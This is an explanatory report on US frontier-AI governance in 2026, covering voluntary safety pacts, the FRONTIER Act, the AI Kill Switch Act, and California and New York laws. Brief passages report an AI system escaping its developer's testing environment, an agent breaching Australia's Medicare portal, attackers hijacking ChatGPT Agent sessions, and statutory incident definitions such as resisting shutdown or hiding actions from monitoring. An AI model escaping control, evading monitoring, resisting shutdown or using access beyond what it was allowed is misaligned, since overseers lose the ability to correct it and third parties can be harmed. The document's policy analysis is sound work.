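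The public has seen few of the results. In late 2024 the centre and its British counterpart published reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. The centre's published work in 2026 included tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, which it could study without their makers' agreement because their weights were open. ABC News reported that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research. In October one of its partners, the data company Scale AI, published a test of models' risks in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

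At least one test led to a repair. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take over a session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But OpenAI chose to disclose this, and there are only a few public reports for more than 40 evaluations, so outsiders cannot work out how often a test changed a model or delayed its release.

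### When voluntary schemes work

Defenders of voluntary schemes argue that companies keep promises when they gain from doing so or expect something worse if they don't. Experience in other industries gives this some support. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants. They had reason to cooperate, because an accident at one plant could have turned the public against all of them, a federal regulator was watching, and poor ratings could raise a company's insurance costs. Researchers generally regard the arrangement as a success.

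The chemical industry had similar hopes for Responsible Care, the programme it began after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, but for years the programme had no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

The AI evidence fits both parts of this argument. In Wang and colleagues' study, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. Forum members had more at stake if regulation came, though they were also large companies with staff to write safety reports. The 2015 information-sharing law also gives companies a definite benefit, legal protection, for taking part.

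The scores also stop at the end of 2024, when Executive Order 14110 was still in force and the Biden administration was preparing a regulation. They are weak evidence of how companies behaved in 2025, after the threat of regulation had receded, or since June 2026, when the government's use of export controls gave companies a new reason to cooperate.

In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a newer voluntary safety pact, which will test the argument again. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that six developers are involved in the pact, called the Accord on Super Intelligence, and that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. ABC News reported that, as of early November, the administration had not said how it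 would check whether the companies were keeping to the pact.

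## What federal bills and state laws add to an order

Only a law can turn promises like these into duties. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). None that would regulate frontier models had become law by 5 December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then has to be reintroduced. California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

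### From a discussion draft to the FRONTIER Act

Two days after Trump signed the June order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Members circulate discussion drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would override state AI laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos had persuaded her.

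The draft combined reporting duties for frontier developers with compulsory outside audits, whistleblower protection and civil penalties, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues in *US Federal*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that it also included a voluntary federal testing programme and a duty to disclose mass layoffs linked to AI. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate AI model development for three years. Trahan had already faced significant pushback over this provision, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers doubted the draft would get out of committee.

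On 23 July the six members behind the draft introduced a much shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House sent it to two committees the same day, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records, and no committee vote has followed. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden used in 2023, and its duties grow with the size of the developer:

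- Any developer that has trained such a model, or started to, must publish a report on it by the time of release. It must also tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It has to pay for an independent audit every year and register with the department.
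- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its safeguards at least every six months.

A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Developers would not need the verifier's approval to release a model, and the bill itself sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice. But they would have to publish the verifier's report, with sensitive parts removed, and the verifier would have to refer any imminent danger to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

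The bill also covers models that a company uses only internally, which the June order does not cover. Larger developers would normally send the department a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. One sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointed out that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The sponsors left out the draft's whistleblower protection, which is a loss because employees are often the first to know about such an escape.

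### Emergency orders and the Fable 5 dispute

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the secretary decided there was no time.

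If this had been the law on 12 June 2026, when Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic, Lutnick would have had to describe the danger with reasonable particularity, state what would end the restriction, and send Congress a copy within three days. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing within ten days, seen the information he relied on, and received a decision within 30 days of asking. The order would have lapsed after 45 days at most, unless Lutnick replaced it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed.

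Anthropic would have had little help from a court at first. The bill bars judges from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except for claims that the law or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so the dispute could have ended before ordinary court review began. But Lutnick might not have been able to issue the order at all, because he would have had to find an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak exposed only a few minor flaws, he probably could not have made that finding.

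The bill would make this procedure the only way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed in any other way. This responds directly to the events of June, but an official could avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for the restriction. Lutnick relied partly on the possibility of the models reaching foreign military intelligence services, and a court might treat that as a separate ground.

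### A shutdown switch and a compulsory test

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists it as in committee. The bill would apply to hosted systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to cut off users and shut the system down.

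The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, could order a shutdown only after determining that an incident had occurred. Incidents include a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring or escaping control, and unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The definition excludes structured testing, so a jailbreak that researchers found in a test would probably not justify an order.

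A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and would have an answer within five days, with silence counting as a refusal. It could also go to the D.C. Circuit without waiting for a final order, so court review would be faster than under the FRONTIER Act. The bill contains no clause overriding state safety laws. It would not cover a developer that only publishes a model's weights and does not host the model.

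A 2025 Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal goes furthest on testing. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the government before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the tests, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the fine for refusing at $1 million a day or more. The bill also uses the 10^26 threshold. It would provide the compulsory review that Steve Bannon and other conservatives wanted from the June order.

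### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier AI law, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and protect whistleblowers. They must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, and state lawmakers later amended it to resemble SB 53 more closely.

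| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | Hosts of systems that took over $100 million of computing, with $500 million in yearly revenue from them | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
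| Incident report due | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | Commerce Department, US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | Department of Homeland Security | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum civil fine | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | $2 million a day; $20 million under the emergency section | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
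| Emergency shutdown power | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Status on 5 December 2026 | In committee | In committee | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Small differences in definitions matter more than the deadlines. SB 53 treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, while the FRONTIER Act would count the theft alone. If a hacker copied a model's weights but had not yet used them to hurt anyone, the theft would therefore require a federal report but not a California one.

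More states are following. Illinois lawmakers passed a transparency bill for the largest models in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors present it as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". For frontier safety, that patchwork is still fairly limited, because New York largely copied California, and California can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal rule.

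The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about disclosure, audits or incident reports that concern catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether "new" would spare SB 53, which is already in force, or cover any duty that goes beyond the federal ones. The ban has no expiry date, whereas the ban in the June draft would have lasted three years. It also protects every AI developer, including those too small to have federal duties, so states could not add such requirements for them. States would keep their laws on children's safety, state purchasing and the use of AI by other businesses.

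### Why an order cannot displace state law

After two attempts in Congress failed in 2025, Trump tried to remove state AI laws by executive order, issuing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. In July, the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were again looking for a way to pass similar language in November.

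The Constitution's Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. It does not mention executive orders. A federal agency's regulation can override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Texas did not have to follow a memorandum in which President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply with an international court's judgment about Mexican prisoners.

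Executive Order 14365 therefore told officials to use powers they already had:

- The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- The Commerce Department had to make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants.
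- The federal communications and trade commissions had to consider standards or policies that would override state rules.

None of these steps, including naming a state law on a list, cancels the law by itself. A judge still has to find that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and the order is neither. Congress did not mention AI in the broadband programme's conditions, so a state that lost money could argue that the department had added its own condition. The communications commission would have to show that its statutes, which cover subjects such as telephones and broadcasting, extend to AI models.

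The task force began work in January 2026. In April the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado over a state law on discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It could have made that argument without an executive order. In May Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but lawmakers had already postponed the original law in 2025 and had been arguing about how to change it.

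SB 53 survived the order's first year. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested each federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). This is right about a president acting alone but slightly too strong about agencies, since Congress could give an agency that power. A state legislature that fears a lawsuit or the loss of broadband money may still drop a bill that no court would have struck down.

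### Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive set out on 30 November 2026 five elements he wants from Congress: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and a managed pace for the most advanced models (Amodei, 2026). Embedded evaluators are outside inspectors who work within a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

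The speed limit would be the most unusual part. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. The FRONTIER Act has no waiting period and lets the government stop training only in an emergency.

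David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for a regulator that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Sacks had told reporters in September that developers were responsible for their products' safety and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Carney (2026) made a related complaint that month in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that large companies do not need to capture rules they wrote themselves.

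The objection has some force. Anthropic can pay for inspectors and auditors, and wait 90 days, more easily than a new competitor can, and a company that helps write a test has an advantage in passing it. Licensed verifiers would also depend on a few rich clients for their income, although the FRONTIER Act requires rules on conflicts of interest and annual reports on whether verifiers are independent.

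How far the charge applies depends on the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties fall only on companies with $5 billion in revenue, so a start-up would avoid most of them until it was very large. Anthropic and OpenAI would be among the first companies subject to them. The alternative is also open to capture. Three of the largest laboratories edited the unpublished framework in draft, and nobody outside could object to what they asked for, whereas a public bill at least lets competitors see which companies each clause favours.

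Anthropic's earlier proposal, from June, also gives a reason to doubt that the company simply wants a lighter federal law. Anthropic wanted fines tied to global revenue that would rise with repeated violations, and state laws to stay unless Congress passed something at least as strict as its proposal (Quartz, 2026). Even so, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for the November plan outside Anthropic.

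### Order, regulation and statute compared

| | Executive order | Regulation | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to months | Often a year or more | Often years, though Congress can act in days |
| Who is bound | Federal officials; companies only through a statute or contract | Anyone within the power Congress gave the agency | Anyone within Congress's constitutional powers |
| Penalties | None of its own; officials can lose their jobs | Those the statute allows | Fines and prison |
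| Power to compel information | From agencies | From companies, if a statute allows it | From companies, with subpoenas if Congress provides them |
| Money | Existing funds only | Existing funds, and fees if a statute allows them | New funds, fees and staff |
| Preemption of state law | None by itself | Yes, within the agency's delegated power | Yes, if Congress chooses |
| Public participation | None required | Comments on a published draft | Through elected members; hearings are usual but optional |
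| Court review | Hard to challenge directly; easier once an agency acts | A court can strike it down as unlawful or arbitrary | A court can strike it down only if it is unconstitutional |
| Ease of repeal | A president's signature | Usually another rulemaking | Another statute, or an expiry date |

A statute is the strongest of the three on almost every row except speed. Even after it passes, it often works slowly because Congress leaves the details to an agency's regulation. A president can use that time by issuing an order for the agency to start preparing at once.

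### Reporting a cyber incident within 72 hours

Suppose a developer's engineers conclude that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest model. The government wants to know within 72 hours so that it can look for the thief and warn likely targets.

By executive order, the president can have CISA open an incident reporting line within a week and staff it around the clock. The president can also direct agencies to require incident reports within 72 hours in new and renewed AI contracts. A developer that misses the deadline breaches its contract and may lose the business. A developer without such a contract has no duty to report, and CISA cannot fine it for staying silent. Its lawyers may well advise against reporting, because an order cannot protect the company from lawsuits over what it reveals.

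The president could also try to compel reports under the Defense Production Act, but that would raise the same legal doubts as Biden's reporting requirement did.

An agency would need a statute that covers the company before it could require reports by regulation. The closest existing statute is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which calls for reports to CISA within 72 hours. Congress left CISA to define who must report and what counts as an incident, and no company has to report under the act until the final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version.

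Congress wrote that act for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, so CISA would have to justify including an AI developer that belonged to none of the usual sectors. If the rule applied, CISA could ask a company that failed to report for information, then issue a subpoena, then go to court. Companies that reported would have some protection from lawsuits based on their reports.

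Under the FRONTIER Act, the reporting period would start once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. Here, that is Monday at 9 am, even if the intruder got in weeks earlier. The bill lists unauthorized copying of the weights as an incident, so the developer would have to report it to the Commerce Department by Thursday at 9 am. If it waited until the following Monday, it would be four days late and could be fined up to $4 million.

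A $4 million fine is less than 0.1% of three years' sales for a company with $5 billion in revenue. The fine might matter less than an injunction or the embarrassment of a public lawsuit, which is a good argument for penalties that grow with revenue. The reporting line would not exist on the first day, because the department would have 180 days to set it up.

The bill would also leave out some serious incidents. If a criminal used a public model to break into one hospital and caused $20 million in damage, the developer would probably not have to report it, because it had kept control of the model and the damage was well below $1 billion. The bill might have required OpenAI to tell the Commerce Department within three days about the agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal, but only if the breach counted as a "loss of control", a term the bill leaves undefined. It would not have required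 OpenAI to tell Australia.

### The case against legislating now

Critics of early legislation can point to the threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the Senate testing bill. The threshold dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to build models with dangerous hacking skills using less computing. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so they would need a new law from Congress to cover a small model that turned out to be unusually good at writing exploits. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar problem with its $100 million threshold, because the same money buys more computing every year, but it requires officials to update the definition annually.

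Verification may be even harder to write into law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticised OpenAI's proposal for describing preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the system would need. The FRONTIER Act is more specific about who assesses a developer, but it leaves most of the methods to regulations and the verifiers' own plans.

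The bill's requirements would take effect slowly. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the Commerce Department used all the time allowed, the department would issue the licensing rules on 28 August. Even if it licensed the first verifier that day, the largest developers would have until late August 2028 to hire one. Developers could release several generations of models in those 18 months.

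This argument is stronger against detailed technical rules than against rules in general. A law could require companies to report stolen model weights, or guarantee a hearing to a company whose model officials want to suspend, without relying on a benchmark. The Institute for Law & AI argued that the government was using legally questionable powers, designed without frontier AI in mind, and giving the affected company no due process. Those powers remain in place while Congress waits, and the institute said Congress should fix the problem as soon as possible.

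A weak federal law could also be worse than none. If Congress permanently blocked state rules and then failed to update its own, developers would have a single outdated standard that no state could improve on. The three-year limit in the June draft would have prevented this by restoring the states' powers if Congress did nothing.

Politics is the most immediate obstacle. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but did not expect quick progress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that their leaders had joined calls for a bill, though the White House might not welcome it. They would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, then either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a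 veto. The most plausible bargain is the one Obernolte and Trahan tried, in which Republicans accept duties for developers and Democrats accept limits on the states.
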